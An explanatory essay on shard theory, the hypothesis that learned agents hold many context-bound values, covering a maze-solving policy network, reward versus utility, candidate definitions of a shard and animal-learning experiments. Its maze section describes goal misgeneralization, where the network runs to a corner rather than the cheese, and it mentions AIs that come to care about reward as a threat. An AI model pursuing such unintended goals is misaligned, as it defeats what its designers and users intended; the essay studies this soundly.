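# Shards in shard theory: what they are and how they might be defined precisely

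## Background: reward, utility and the idea of many context-bound values

Shard theory is a hypothesis about what values are and how learning systems, including human brains and artificial neural networks, acquire them. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in September 2022. They propose that a person or a trained network has many separate learned computations, which they call shards, rather than a single overall goal. Each shard becomes active in certain situations and, while active, pushes decisions in a particular direction.

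The idea drew attention among people who work on AI safety because, if it is right, predicting what an AI system will do in a new situation requires knowing which shards it contains and what activates them. That is hard without knowing what counts as a shard. In December 2022, the researcher Lawrence Chan, writing as LawrenceC, could find no very precise definition and no procedure for identifying a given agent's shards. As of late 2026, there is still no agreed definition.

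### A network that learns to find cheese

In reinforcement learning a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that whatever led to high reward becomes more likely. The main example below is a maze-running network that Langosco and colleagues trained and that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later analyzed in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Its input is a 64-by-64-pixel picture of a maze with a mouse and a piece of cheese somewhere in it. At each step the mouse can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Reaching the cheese brings a reward of 10.

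The network is a policy, meaning a rule that turns what an agent observes into probabilities of actions. It has 3.5 million adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The picture goes in at one end, passes through 15 layers of arithmetic, and five raw scores come out at the other, one per action. These scores are the logits. A standard function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$, then

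$$P(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Suppose the logits are 2 for up, 1 for right and 0 for the other three actions. The probabilities are then about 56% for up, 21% for right and 8% for each of the rest. If some part of the network adds 1 to the logit for right, up and right become equally likely, at about 42% each. In general, adding $b$ to one logit multiplies the odds of that action against any other by $e^b$, while adding the same amount to all five leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shard theorists speak of a computation that "pushes" a decision. In a network like this one, the most literal reading is that the computation raises some logits relative to others.

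Training starts from random weights and a great deal of blundering about. Say the mouse goes right at some point and reaches the cheese 20 steps later. How much credit does that one move get? Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organization, gives the standard answer: what reinforces an individual action is its return, the sum of the rewards that come after it, with later ones counting for less. If each step of delay shaves 1% off, the move earns $10 \times 0.99^{20}$, or about 8.2. The simplest training algorithm of this family then changes the weights $w$ by

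$$\Delta w = \alpha \, G \, \nabla_w \log P(a)$$

where $G$ is the return, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and the last term is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly makes the chosen action more probable. Moves that came before a lot of reward become more likely in that situation, and also in other situations that the network processes in a similar way. (The maze network's actual algorithm, proximal policy optimization, compares the return with a learned forecast of it and limits the size of each update. The principle is the same.)

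Reward appears only in that formula. The network does not get it as an input, and it plays no part once training stops, so whatever the finished network steers toward has to be in the weights. Pope said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that reward is not the trained system's values but "the chisel that shapes those values". This is hard to dispute as a description of the arithmetic, but people disagree about what values the training produces.

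The maze experiment shows why that is a real question. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so running to the cheese and running to the corner would have earned about the same reward. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes, but in others it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This is usually called goal misgeneralization, which means that in new conditions a system competently pursues something other than what its designers intended.

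### Activations, circuits and directions

Several proposed definitions of a shard refer to parts of a network, so the reader needs a few terms from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks.

Activations are the numbers that each layer computes while the network runs. They differ from one picture to the next, while the weights stay fixed after training. Mini and colleagues examined the 32,768 activations at a point about halfway through the maze network. These form 128 grids of 16 by 16, each a coarse map of the maze. A circuit is a set of connected weights and activations that does some recognizable job, such as locating the cheese and raising the logits of moves toward it. Nobody has a general rule for where one circuit stops and the next begins, so any definition of a shard that relies on circuits is also imprecise.

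One can also treat all 32,768 numbers as one long vector. An activation direction is then a pattern across the whole vector that represents one feature, such as the presence of cheese. A steering vector is such a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the network is running, to change its behavior without retraining it. They can make one by running the network on the same maze with and without cheese and taking the difference between the activations.

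A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding directions when nobody knows in advance which ones to look for. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed stock:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i \, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

The hope is that each direction $d_i$ will correspond to something a person can recognize. Nothing in the training guarantees it.

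### Utility functions

The theory that shard theorists most often argue against comes from economics and decision theory. A utility function $U$ gives every outcome a single score, the same in all contexts. An expected-utility maximizer takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average score, weighted by how probable the action makes them:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

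Suppose a mouse of this kind assigns a utility of 10 to cheese, 4 to the corner and 0 to anything else. It must choose between a path that certainly leads to the corner and one that leads to the cheese with probability 0.3. The cheese path has an expected utility of 3 and the corner path 4, so the mouse heads for the corner. If the probability rises to 0.5, the cheese path has an expected utility of 5, so the mouse heads for the cheese. The mouse behaves differently in the two situations even though its utilities are the same. Observing that an agent does different things in different situations is therefore not enough to show that it has many context-bound values.

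Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change an agent's weights, while utility is a number that the agent supposedly uses to make choices. They are easy to confuse because both go with good outcomes, but an agent could in principle maximize a utility function that has little to do with the reward that shaped it.

Doubts about whether real decision-makers fit the formula are much older than shard theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* surveys many theories that depart from it. One example came up on AXRP, whose host, Daniel Filan, remarked that some people would rather not have an Oreo near them because they know they would then want to eat it. Pope argues that a person with one fixed utility for eating Oreos and another for being fit would simply balance the two, and would have no reason to hide the cookie, since hiding it only throws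 away information. The behavior makes sense if the wish to be fit is active when the person is thinking in the abstract and the wish for the cookie becomes active at the sight of it. While only the first wish is active, the person can keep the cookie out of sight so that the second never becomes active.

The Oreo example is good but not decisive. Resisting a visible cookie may be unpleasant, and a utility function that penalizes unpleasant struggles would also favor keeping the cookies in the cupboard. The example does show that the simplest utility function, with one term for cookies and one for fitness, leaves something out.

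### A single goal, or a bag of tricks

Pope and Turner wrote against two common pictures of what training produces.

The rational agent model, as LawrenceC calls it, treats a trained agent as maximizing one thing. He notes that people often take this to be the reward itself, or something computed from it, and gives an argument for expecting this. Training selects for agents that get high reward. A network that has only seen mazes with cheese in the corner can earn high reward by following a stand-in such as "go to the corner". But as the tasks become more varied, fewer stand-ins match reward in all of them, so training should increasingly favor agents that represent the reward and pursue it directly.

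A reply posted under his article objects to the word "selects". If AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, could trigger a glitch worth a million points of reward by performing 300 exact actions in a row, a true reward maximizer would do it. Training would almost certainly never produce that behavior, because the weights change only in response to what the program has actually done, and it would never try that exact sequence. The reply seems correct, but it shows only that training does not pick the best conceivable collector of reward. A system trained on many tasks, and able to reason about its training, might still care about reward, and Redwood Research still treats AIs that care about reward, or something close to it, as a threat to plan for. LawrenceC himself settles on a comparison he credits to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in which treating reward as the agent's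 target is like Newtonian mechanics, a good first approximation, and treating it as a chisel is like general relativity.

The second picture, common among skeptics of deep learning, is that a trained network is a loose collection of shallow heuristics, each tied to some surface feature of the training data. The maze network would contain thousands of rules such as "wall above, gap to the right, go right", and it would have no goal. We would expect such a system to do badly when conditions change, but the maze network often made its way through unfamiliar mazes to one of two sensible places. This counts against the second picture. It also counts against a single goal of reaching only the cheese or only the corner, but it is consistent with a maximizer that gives some weight to both, like the imaginary mouse above.

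Shard theory combines features of both views. As in the bag of heuristics, shards are many and learned, and each is active in particular contexts. But shards can be about things, such as cheese or friends, and they can chain together and build on one another until the whole can plan.

### The central claim, and six readings of it

The full claim, made in September 2022, is that an agent's values are influences on its decisions, formed by past reinforcement events and activated by particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short notice of the essay, gives the example of friendship. Seeing a friend smile triggers reward in the brain. The brain's learning process then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough of this, the person has a "friendship-shard", which activates when the friend is nearby and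 inclines the person to spend time with them again. A month before the essay appeared, Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, had similarly described the research program's aim as explaining how the reinforcement an agent receives relates to the values it ends up with.

"Value" is a broad term here, covering both a lifelong commitment to honesty and a passing urge for a donut. "Context" is also broad, because a shard responds to whatever reaches it inside the brain or network, which can include the agent's own thoughts. On AXRP, Pope suggests that a shard might activate when a person notices that they are thinking rudely, and make their next thought kinder, with nothing visible from outside.

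LawrenceC observes that shard theory does not require the parts of an agent to be rational, unlike models that divide the mind into subagents, each with its own utility function. It is stricter than its rivals, he says, in requiring every value to trace back to past reinforcement. He also lists what the theory leaves open: what form a shard's influence takes, how much weight each shard has, and how the influences combine into one action. These gaps allow quite different answers to what a shard is, and six are in circulation.

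- A shard is a trace of reinforcement history: the collection of computations that the same kind of past reward built up. This is close to the original definition of 2022, in which a baby's rewards for tasting sugar produce a juice-shard.
- A shard is an action bias, anything in the agent that makes certain actions more likely in certain contexts. A reflex would qualify.
- A shard is a small goal-seeker, which favors actions because of where they lead. If someone blocked the usual route to the cheese, a cheese-shard of this kind would favor another route.
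- A shard is a circuit that can switch on independently of the others. Turner moved to a definition along these lines in 2024.
- A shard is a direction in the network's parameters, one of a few recurring patterns into which the changes made by training might break down. This puts the shard in the weights, whereas an activation direction exists only while the network is running.
- "Shard" is a new name for something that psychologists, roboticists or neuroscientists already had a word for.

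Some of these definitions are compatible, and one thing could easily be both a circuit and an action bias. But they can imply different numbers of shards in the same network. In the maze training, every piece of cheese lay near the top-right corner, so each reward strengthened both the tendency to seek cheese and the tendency to seek the corner. These tendencies look like one shard if a shard is defined by a shared history of reward, but they may well be two if the test is whether they can switch on separately.

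## The 2022 definition: computations that share a history of reinforcement

Pope and Turner reached their definition through a story about how a baby comes to want juice. They assume that most of the fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out close to random. On AXRP, Pope added that genes do fix how the cortices are structured at birth, but he thinks this structure carries little information about behavior. They also assume that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong, and so learns a world model, a representation of things and of what follows from its actions. Finally, they assume that crude inborn circuits produce reward in response to signals such as sugar on the tongue, and that reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it. On this view, human values are "sets of contextually activated heuristics" (quoted in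 the 2024 review *shard theory is it true for humans*), and genes do not specify them individually.

### Values and contexts

Pope and Turner use "value" broadly enough to include a craving for donuts. Philosophers would more naturally call this a desire, and Pope and Turner concede that few people would list donuts among their values. They keep the broad sense partly because people often have desires they don't want. For example, someone with a fear of spiders may want to lose it. In shard terms, the fear is one influence on the person's decisions. Other influences become active when the person thinks about what they want to be like, and these push toward getting rid of the fear.

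On AXRP, Pope described values a little differently. He said people's values lie both in which plans they think of and in how they rank them. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. Filan objected that what comes to mind also depends on what is familiar or easy, which has little to do with values. Pope answered that what we call values tends to be what other people approve of and what we would want to keep on reflection. Most people want to go on being good people, but would not mind a pill that made them better at one programming language than at another. This account is closer to ordinary usage, and it brings back a test, approval on reflection, that the 2022 definition leaves out. Under that definition, a craving counts whether or not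 anybody approves of it.

Two people in the same situation can also be in different contexts, because a shard's context is only what reaches it inside the brain. For example, two babies might face the same blank wall, each with a pouch of juice behind her, but only one saw her pouch a moment ago. Both now see the same thing, but a circuit that receives information about where the juice is will get different inputs in the two babies.

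### How a baby comes to want juice

Suppose that genes supply a circuit that monitors the taste buds and the body's need for food, and produces reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. (Pope and Turner made up this circuit for the sake of the story.)

The baby first gets juice by luck, when she picks up a pouch within reach and sips from it. The sugar produces reward, and the learning process strengthens the computations that led to the sip. After some repetitions she has a reflex to move her arm toward a pouch in the middle of her visual field. The reflex works only for juice she can see, because without a world model she can't act differently depending on whether there is a pouch behind her.

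Predictive learning then gives her a rough model of the room. Suppose the model represents a pouch behind her, and she happens to turn round. The pouch comes into view, the old reflex fires, and she drinks. The reward strengthens grabbing, and it also strengthens her tendency to turn round when her model represents juice behind her. Her behavior around juice now depends partly on her beliefs about things she can't currently see.

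Planning also develops through reinforcement. The baby's brain already predicts what her movements will do, so reward can strengthen rules such as "if this movement will probably bring a juice pouch into view, make it". Other rewards have strengthened other influences on her behavior, such as one that draws her toward a friendly adult. If she kept turning back and forth between the juice and the adult, she would get neither. Pope and Turner expect learning to eliminate this dithering, so that she settles on one plan.

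They describe the settling as bidding. When the juice-shard is active, it favors plans that lead to juice according to the world model, and it may count against plans that don't. They argue that it bids for juice rather than reward because the reward strengthened thoughts that involved juice. Other shards bid for other things in the same way. Pope and Turner suspect that people plan by greedy search, which means extending whichever half-formed plan currently looks best, and that much of the judgment of what looks best comes from shards. In 2022 bidding was still a metaphor, because they did not say how large a bid is or how the brain combines several of them.

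The story shows how a desire for juice could arise from random wiring and a simple sugar signal. It is not evidence that babies' brains work this way, and Pope and Turner call it speculation. They leave out imitation, culture and moral reasoning, each of which can change what a person values without any obvious reward.

### The definition and its parts

*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* uses Pope and Turner's wording, in which a shard consists of "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". "Downstream" means that the events helped to cause the computations. The baby's juice-shard is therefore everything in her decision-making that the rewards for drinking juice built up. It includes the grabbing reflex, the tendency to turn round and the planning rule, each of which is a subshard.

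Pope and Turner allow the subshards of a shard to have different targets, although the parts of the juice-shard share one. A person's family-shard, they say, might contain one subshard that steers toward the family being happy and another that steers toward their mother being proud of them. These can conflict if, for example, a job on another continent would make the mother proud and everyone at home miserable. One subshard would then favor taking the job and the other would oppose it. They belong to the same shard only because rewards from time with the family produced both.

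This is hard to reconcile with the usual gloss that a shard pushes decisions in a particular direction, because the family-shard as a whole has no single direction. Turner seems to have accepted this, since he wrote that "family shard" is just an abstraction, a name for a mixed set of subshards with a similar history. If so, the subshards, not the shard, explain what the person decides.

### Where shards should be strongest

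The definition becomes more useful with the further claim that a shard activates most strongly in situations similar to those in which reward strengthened it. Pope and Turner base this claim on their experience with reinforcement learning, on introspection and on how people seem to behave. They also mention theoretical arguments for it but do not give them.

Their main example is the philosopher Peter Singer's drowning child. Most people would wade into a pond to save a child even if it ruined expensive shoes, yet few of them give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that people have mostly been rewarded for helping children in person, perhaps through an inborn circuit that responds to smiles. Seeing a child in trouble would then activate the child-shard much more strongly than merely knowing about one. They give similar explanations for why people do not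 offer a hundred times as much to protect a hundred times as many children, why people obey an authority figure more in a laboratory than elsewhere, and why some shoppers avoid the supermarket aisle with the sweets.

This is plausible, but Singer's case is weak evidence for it. The person at the pond also knows that help will work, that nobody else is there to give it, and that walking on would be shameful. Any of these could explain the difference without any appeal to past rewards. Comparing people with different histories would be a better test. If the explanation is right, someone who has spent years raising money for distant children and receiving grateful letters from them should be unusually moved by news of a faraway disaster.

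A theory that could explain any behavior after the fact would have little value, and Pope and Turner use an invented example to argue that theirs can't. Suppose someone claimed that people reliably become more timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, and are then easier to sell things to. People may have had pleasant experiences of looking at sunflowers, but those would strengthen the tendency to go and look at them. Pope and Turner can find no history of rewards that would produce timidity, so they conclude that there is no sunflower-timidity-shard and that the claim is false.

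One could probably invent a history of reinforcement, though. Adults praise children for being quiet and doing as they are told in gardens and on country walks, and a field of sunflowers is a bit like a garden. Turner was not persuaded when a reader suggested a link through calm, natural places, and the link does sound far-fetched. But to rule it out, we would need to know how closely a new situation has to resemble the old ones.

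Pope and Turner also count the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it, among the biases that shards help to explain. They mention a pigeon experiment that seems to go against this explanation, particularly in its "uncorrelated" condition. *Sunk Cost* (Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe, 2012) reports four pigeon experiments, the last of which matches that description.

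In it, a pigeon pecked a green key 0, 10, 15 or 20 times and then chose between going back to green and switching to a red key, where ten pecks always brought food. For four of the birds, green required 30 pecks in total. After 10 pecks, these birds went back to green about 77% of the time, although this meant another 20 pecks when 10 on red would have brought food. With so few birds, that result fell just short of statistical significance. After 15 pecks, they went back about 88% of the time, which was clearly more than chance. For the other four birds, green required a further 10, 15, 20 or 30 pecks at random, however much they had already pecked. These birds strongly preferred red regardless of how many times they had pecked green.

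If being partway through a task activated a shard for finishing it, the birds with the unpredictable key should have carried on too. The number of pecks remaining doesn't explain why they didn't. If the four requirements came up equally often, finishing on the unpredictable key would have taken 18.75 more pecks on average, slightly fewer than the 20 that birds in the other group usually chose to make.

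A shard theorist can reply that the two groups had different histories. In the first group, each peck on green signalled that food was getting closer, so food could reinforce carrying on after a certain number of pecks. In the second group, the number of pecks already made predicted nothing. This reply is reasonable, and Pope and Turner allowed that they might have misapplied their own theory. But it relies on a fine distinction between two similar histories, and no one would have known in advance from the definition to draw it.

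### Sorting computations by their origin

The definition groups computations by what caused them, but the theory uses shards to explain what an agent does now, which depends only on its present wiring. Suppose one team trains the maze network to find cheese, and another team trains a network with rewards for something else and by chance ends up with exactly the same 3.5 million weights. The two networks give the same logits for every picture, but under the 2022 definition they have different shards, because different rewards reinforced their computations. A network with the same weights typed in by hand would have no shards, because it would have no history of reinforcement.

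Nobody will ever come across such a set of networks, but ordinary cases have the same problem. A language model learns most of what it does by predicting text, before it receives any reward. Suppose it picks up the habit of answering rudeness with rudeness from that text. This is a learned computation that is active in some contexts and pushes the output in a particular direction. It counts as a shard under the 2022 definition only if reward later helped shape it, although the model would behave the same way in either case.

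Building the history into the definition also makes the theory harder to test. If shards come from reinforcement by definition, no observation could show that they don't. If no reward produced a sunflower-shard, then there isn't one, but sunflowers might still make people timid in some other way. The claim that all contextual influences on decisions come from reinforcement, however, could turn out to be false. The aim that Udell gave the program in *Shard Theory* also requires a way to recognize an agent's values without first looking up its reinforcement history.

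The wiki entry *Shard Theory*, on the forum LessWrong, avoids the difficulty by defining shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations". It adds, as a separate claim, that a shard which leads to reward becomes more likely to trigger again on similar inputs. This definition is probably better for research, but it gives no rule for deciding which computations belong to the same shard. Under the 2022 definition, the baby's reflex and her planning rule were parts of one juice-shard because they shared a history of reinforcement.

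Pope and Turner could defend their version by comparing it with biology. Biologists classify animals largely by descent, and an animal that matched a tiger cell for cell but had no tiger ancestors would puzzle them too. They accept this because descent is a good guide to anatomy, including anatomy that nobody has examined yet. A history of reward might be a similar guide to the mind, and it is often possible to find out what brought a person reward as a child, while reading the circuits in their cortex is much harder. The comparison is fair up to a point, but biologists could check their family trees by dissecting animals, and later by reading DNA. Nobody has an independent list of a person's shards to check against their history of reward.

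### When are two rewards similar?

Say a little girl drinks apple juice with her mother on Monday and finds some candy by herself on Tuesday. Her sugar circuit produced both rewards, so if we group rewards by circuit, she is developing a single sugar-shard. If we group them by what she consumed, she will have a juice-shard and a candy-shard. If we group them by who she was with, Monday's reward belongs with her mother's smiles and may contribute to a family-shard. Pope and Turner do not say which kind of similarity they mean, and the number of shards she has depends on which one we use.

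*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (August 2025) proposes a possible answer for artificial networks, which is to compare the changes that rewards make to the weights instead of the rewards themselves. One would record these updates during training and give them to a sparse autoencoder, which would break each one down into a few recurring directions, as it does with activations. An update can contain several directions, and two updates are similar if they share one. Each direction would then be defined as a shard.

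The proposal came without an experiment, and *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* acknowledges the obstacles to running one. Each update contains one number per weight, which makes 3.5 million numbers even for the small maze network, about a hundred times as many as the activations that Mini and colleagues examined. Ten thousand updates, at four bytes a number, would take up 140 gigabytes. A standard autoencoder with a thousand directions would have about 7 billion weights, far more than the network it was supposed to explain. One could save memory by tracking only some of the weights, or by training the autoencoder alongside the network and keeping only recent updates. There may also be no small set of directions that reproduces the updates well, but reinforcement learning on language models seems to change only a small fraction of their weights, which gives some reason for hope.

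If this method worked, it would give "similar" an exact meaning, though perhaps not the one Pope and Turner intended. A baby's first pouch of juice and her thousandth probably change her brain in different ways, because by the thousandth she has long had the reflex and only has planning left to learn. An artificial network that learned in the same stages might show the same pattern. The autoencoder would then put the reflex and the planning rule in separate shards, whereas the 2022 definition puts them in one. The method also requires a record of the training, which nobody has for a human being, and which is also unavailable to someone who receives only a finished network.

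## Whether a shard is a reflex, a habit or a small goal-seeker

A baby might have a rule that moves her arm toward a juice pouch she can see, or one that compares several ways of getting juice. Both are learned computations that influence her decisions when active, but someone predicting what she will do in an unfamiliar kitchen would want to know which she has. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, asked Turner what type of object a shard is, suggesting that it might be a policy, a utility function restricted to a particular context, or something else. The difference matters because a utility function, unlike a policy, needs a separate process to choose an action.

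### Shards as stored behavior

Beren Millidge, who has a background in reinforcement learning and the neuroscience of action, describes a shard as something close to a policy. He starts with two ways to make a decision. A chess program can search many moves ahead on each turn, or it can train beforehand on millions of positions until it produces a good move in one pass, without searching. Researchers call the second method amortized computation, because the work done in training is spread over all the later moves.

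The maze network's training was of this amortized kind, since nothing in the updates required the network to look for reward. Millidge therefore takes shards to be cached behaviors, or more exactly, loosely connected subnetworks that each carry out a behavior reinforced by past reward. A subnetwork becomes more active the more the present situation resembles those in which its behavior was reinforced, and it then raises the scores of certain actions. Shards compete through the softmax, because one action can become more probable only if others become less so. Two shards can therefore compete without either containing any information about the other.

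Millidge finds it harder to say what a coalition of shards would be. He guesses that the early parts of one circuit might also feed into another, so the two tend to become active together and eventually merge. He also points out that a trained network need not contain such subnetworks. It might select an action early and use its remaining layers to carry it out, or its circuits might be too entangled to separate.

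Stored behavior can look purposeful. In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (January 2023), Leon Lang describes how reinforcement could build a tree of actions outward from the reward. In the maze, the network would first learn to step onto cheese in the next square, then to step toward squares from which that move is available, and so on until it had a good move for every square. The mouse would then run to the cheese from anywhere, but the network would never have to represent where the run ends. Lang likens this to deontology, the family of ethical views on which some acts are right whatever they lead to, since the agent now simply makes moves that were once useful only as steps toward reward.

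Millidge says much of this reinvents behaviorism, the school of psychology that explained animal behavior as responses conditioned by past rewards. Turner disagrees because he thinks reinforcement acts on the thoughts active at the time, not on the outward movement. He says that someone who burned their hand on a stove while convinced they were trying to ride a bicycle would become averse to riding bicycles. The stored behavior can then happen entirely inside the head, and a shard can influence a planner without doing any planning itself. LawrenceC's example is a juice-shard that brings a memory of drinking juice to mind because doing so has tended to result in plans that ended in juice.

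This is the strongest case for the action-bias reading. It needs nothing beyond what the training rule is known to do, and it covers a good deal of mental life. But it makes shards too easy to find. LawrenceC observed that one can nearly always cut an agent's policy into fragments, even when the agent perfectly maximizes a single utility function. For example, "When the cheese is likely enough, go for the cheese" is a fragment of the policy of the utility-maximizing mouse that weighed cheese against the corner. If that counts as a shard, the claim that agents are made of shards rules out almost nothing. LawrenceC takes the theory to make a stronger claim, that different shards should be modeled as caring about different things.

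### Shards that negotiate

Udell's *Shard Theory* allows for both reflexes and goal-seekers. A small shard is a circuit that responds to some input with a fixed sequence of behavior, and calling it a planner would not be useful. But the shards together make up most or all of the neocortex, and he thinks the larger ones can become quite intelligent. He models these as players in a negotiation who can affect one another only through the connections between them, the body's movements, and what the brain learns from its own predictions.

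Udell's main example is a student who turns down the best law school that accepted them. The student already dislikes their own selfish streak and expects that years among ambitious lawyers would make it worse. In Udell's terms, the school would repeatedly reinforce the egotistical shard, so the student's other shards prevent this while they still have control. He explains in the same way why most people avoid heroin although they know how strongly it would act on the brain's reward circuits. He also thinks moral philosophy may be a kind of bargaining, in which shards look for one rule that gives each of them what it favors in the situations where it is active. The rule's requirements in other situations hardly matter to any shard, which would explain why moral theories tend to go wrong in strange cases.

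Something in the student's head must be sensitive to consequences, because the law school has not yet changed the student and so cannot have triggered a learned reaction to being changed. Fixed responses to present cues are therefore a poor explanation of the student's choice. But the egotistical shard need not itself be a negotiator. It does nothing in the story, and a single planner that cared about the student's future character would make the same choice. One commenter doubted that shards use sophisticated game theory with each other, and thought it at least as likely that an agent would have one shard that reasons about consequences, or several that merge into one.

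One of LawrenceC's nine theses is that "agentic shards will seize power". He calls a shard agentic if it has a specific goal that it pursues strategically in all contexts. A shard for being healthy, for example, might keep a candy-shard from ever becoming active, as with the hidden Oreo. A shard that is never active is never reinforced, and it slowly loses influence. He adds that training methods that prune unneeded circuits would probably speed this up.

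An agentic shard in this sense operates in all contexts, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of a shard. The more agentic a shard becomes, the less it differs from an ordinary goal, and if one such shard took over completely, the agent would be hard to distinguish from a maximizer of a single utility function. A participant in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, an online discussion from March 2026, raised the same difficulty. The participant had long expected shard theory to fail once a more agentic shard took control, then noticed that LawrenceC lists this takeover as part of the theory, and asked whether the theory was only meant to describe an intermediate stage. Another participant thought shard theory was a better theory of animals than of adult humans. This participant also thought it described present language models fairly well,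 but might stop applying once systems reflect more on their own goals.

### Between a thermostat and a planner

Pope and Turner place shards on a scale. The simplest are if-then rules like the baby's grabbing reflex, and more sophisticated ones query the world model and favor plans based on their predicted results. They estimate that most shards optimize only as much as a thermostat or a bacterium does.

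A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting and turns the heater on when the room is too cold. It will bring the temperature back after someone opens a window, although nothing in it represents windows or what a heater does. If an electrician mistakenly wired it to an air conditioner, it would keep chilling a cold room indefinitely. A swimming bacterium is similar. It changes direction at random, but less often while the sugar concentration is rising, which is enough to carry it toward food. Both reliably reach an end under a range of disturbances, so they do more than carry out a fixed sequence of movements, but neither predicts anything. If most shards are like this, reliably reaching an end is weak evidence of planning.

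Pope and Turner also deny that shards are full subagents, meaning separate agents with their own world models and mental workspaces. Turner guesses that even the most advanced shards have no private world model. He says he mainly wanted to stop readers from imagining homunculi, small people inside the head. One reader thought he had gone too far, arguing that when someone chooses between an apple and a chocolate bar, different memories come to mind about taste, health and perhaps a grandmother's apple pie, and each is a small model of what eating that food leads to. Udell leaves the matter open, since in his account shards share a world model only to the extent that they share the circuits that detect things.

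The scale has drawn criticism from people who like the general idea. The AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that shard theorists were so keen to reject the single rational maximizer that they neglected the most interesting question, which is how rational agents could arise from collections of heuristics. Another critic objected that the theory begins with rules such as "if a diamond is near, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and bargain with one another, with very little explanation of what happens in between. On this view, the same gap already existed in explanations of whole agents, and the theory moves it to the shards inside them. Turner accepted that there was a large gap. He had been trying to sketch in pseudocode how shards might plan and reflect together, but said he had burned out before getting past the introductory material.

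Krakovna made the more basic complaint that Turner used words such as "motivations" without defining them. She added that nothing she had read ruled out modeling shards as subagents that become active in particular contexts and have their own utility functions. She seems to have been right about the 2022 writings. They deny that a shard has a private world model, but several utility functions could use the predictions of one shared model. Turner replied that his predictions about the maze network could be checked even though the ideas behind them were informal, and he had correctly predicted the network's split between the cheese and the corner. But he agreed that the theory needed more precision, and said that the maze project had brought him closer to a mechanistic definition of an agent made of shards. Predicting behavior correctly cannot settle whether shards have utility functions, because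 stored rules for reaching the cheese and the corner could produce the same runs as two small utility functions.

### From heuristic to value

Lang separated three claims that other accounts combine. The weakest is that reinforcement leaves behind sets of computations that were useful for getting reward. A stronger claim is that these computations become active only in a few contexts and add to the scores of actions. The strongest is that they favor plans according to where the world model predicts the plans will lead. Lang tentatively accepted the weakest claim as a definition and took no position on the other two, saying that someone should look inside trained networks to find out.

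He also noticed that the weakest claim excludes some learned computations. A mouse might bump into a wall just before it reaches the cheese, and the update would strengthen bumping along with everything else. Bumping was never useful, so by definition it belongs to no shard, but for a while it influences the mouse as a shard would. Udell expects most such accidents to fade because they do not reliably lead to more reward, leaving at most a few tics.

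A reply posted under Lang's article argues that training should tend to produce shards that steer by predicted outcomes, not only reflexes and habits. The reasoning is that reinforcement shapes shards to steer toward whatever reinforced them, and they will do this most effectively if they respond to the causal link between the agent's choices and that result. The argument is plausible where circumstances vary a lot. But if the juice is always in the same cupboard, a habit would work just as well and need less computation.

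This suggests distinguishing mere heuristics, which depend only on present cues, from values in the stronger sense, which also depend on what the agent predicts each available action will bring about. The distinction is less deep than it sounds, because the baby's planning rule is still an if-then rule. It differs from the grabbing reflex in that its "if" part refers to a prediction, which is enough to make it work in rooms the baby has never seen.

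Thane Ruthenis, who has proposed a model of how values form, draws the line elsewhere. He imagines someone camping in a forest at night who hears crunching and is suddenly alert, without knowing why. This reaction is a heuristic, and the camper cannot use it for much else. Afterward, they can notice what they reacted to and state it as a rule, which lets them pitch the next tent away from a noisy waterfall or warn a child. They can also ask what the reaction was for. If they decide it prevents ambushes, they can make preventing ambushes a goal and work out new precautions, such as watching for movement in tall grass. Ruthenis thinks the goal was only implicit in the heuristic, and that extracting it takes a general ability to solve problems. He expects a capable mind to repeat the process, using each goal to infer a broader one, until a single goal remains.

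Turner thinks the first steps of this account are insightful, but he sees no reason why heuristics should lose control to the problem-solver, since in his view they are what activate it. He expects broad shards, such as those for going home or for making people happy, to carry over to new surroundings without first being compiled into one goal. Turner and Ruthenis also use words differently. Turner reserves "goal" for something that comes up during planning, such as seeing friends more often to serve a friendship-shard. He uses "value" broadly enough to include the camper's alarm, which Ruthenis would treat as evidence of a value.

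A clean division is harder to draw if, as Ruthenis suggests, people's heuristics react to a vividly imagined situation as though it were real. A camper who pictures the crunching sounds may feel some of the alarm and take it into account when choosing a site. A stored reflex could then contribute to planning without changing, as long as something else in the brain supplied the imagined scenes.

### Spoiling the outcome

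Psychologists who study animal learning use a standard test, called outcome devaluation, to find out whether an action depends on its predicted outcome. They train an animal to perform an action for food, make that food unappealing to it on a separate occasion, and then see whether it still performs the action.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an influential version in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. They used the lever food for some rats and the other food for the rest. Both groups had therefore been ill after eating, but only the first had learned to dislike the food the lever used to deliver. The rats were then allowed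 to press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

The rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the others. The test had to withhold the food, because a rat that still got pellets could have tasted something disgusting and learned from that to press less, which is ordinary reinforcement and requires no foresight. Since pressing delivered nothing, the rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, namely that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

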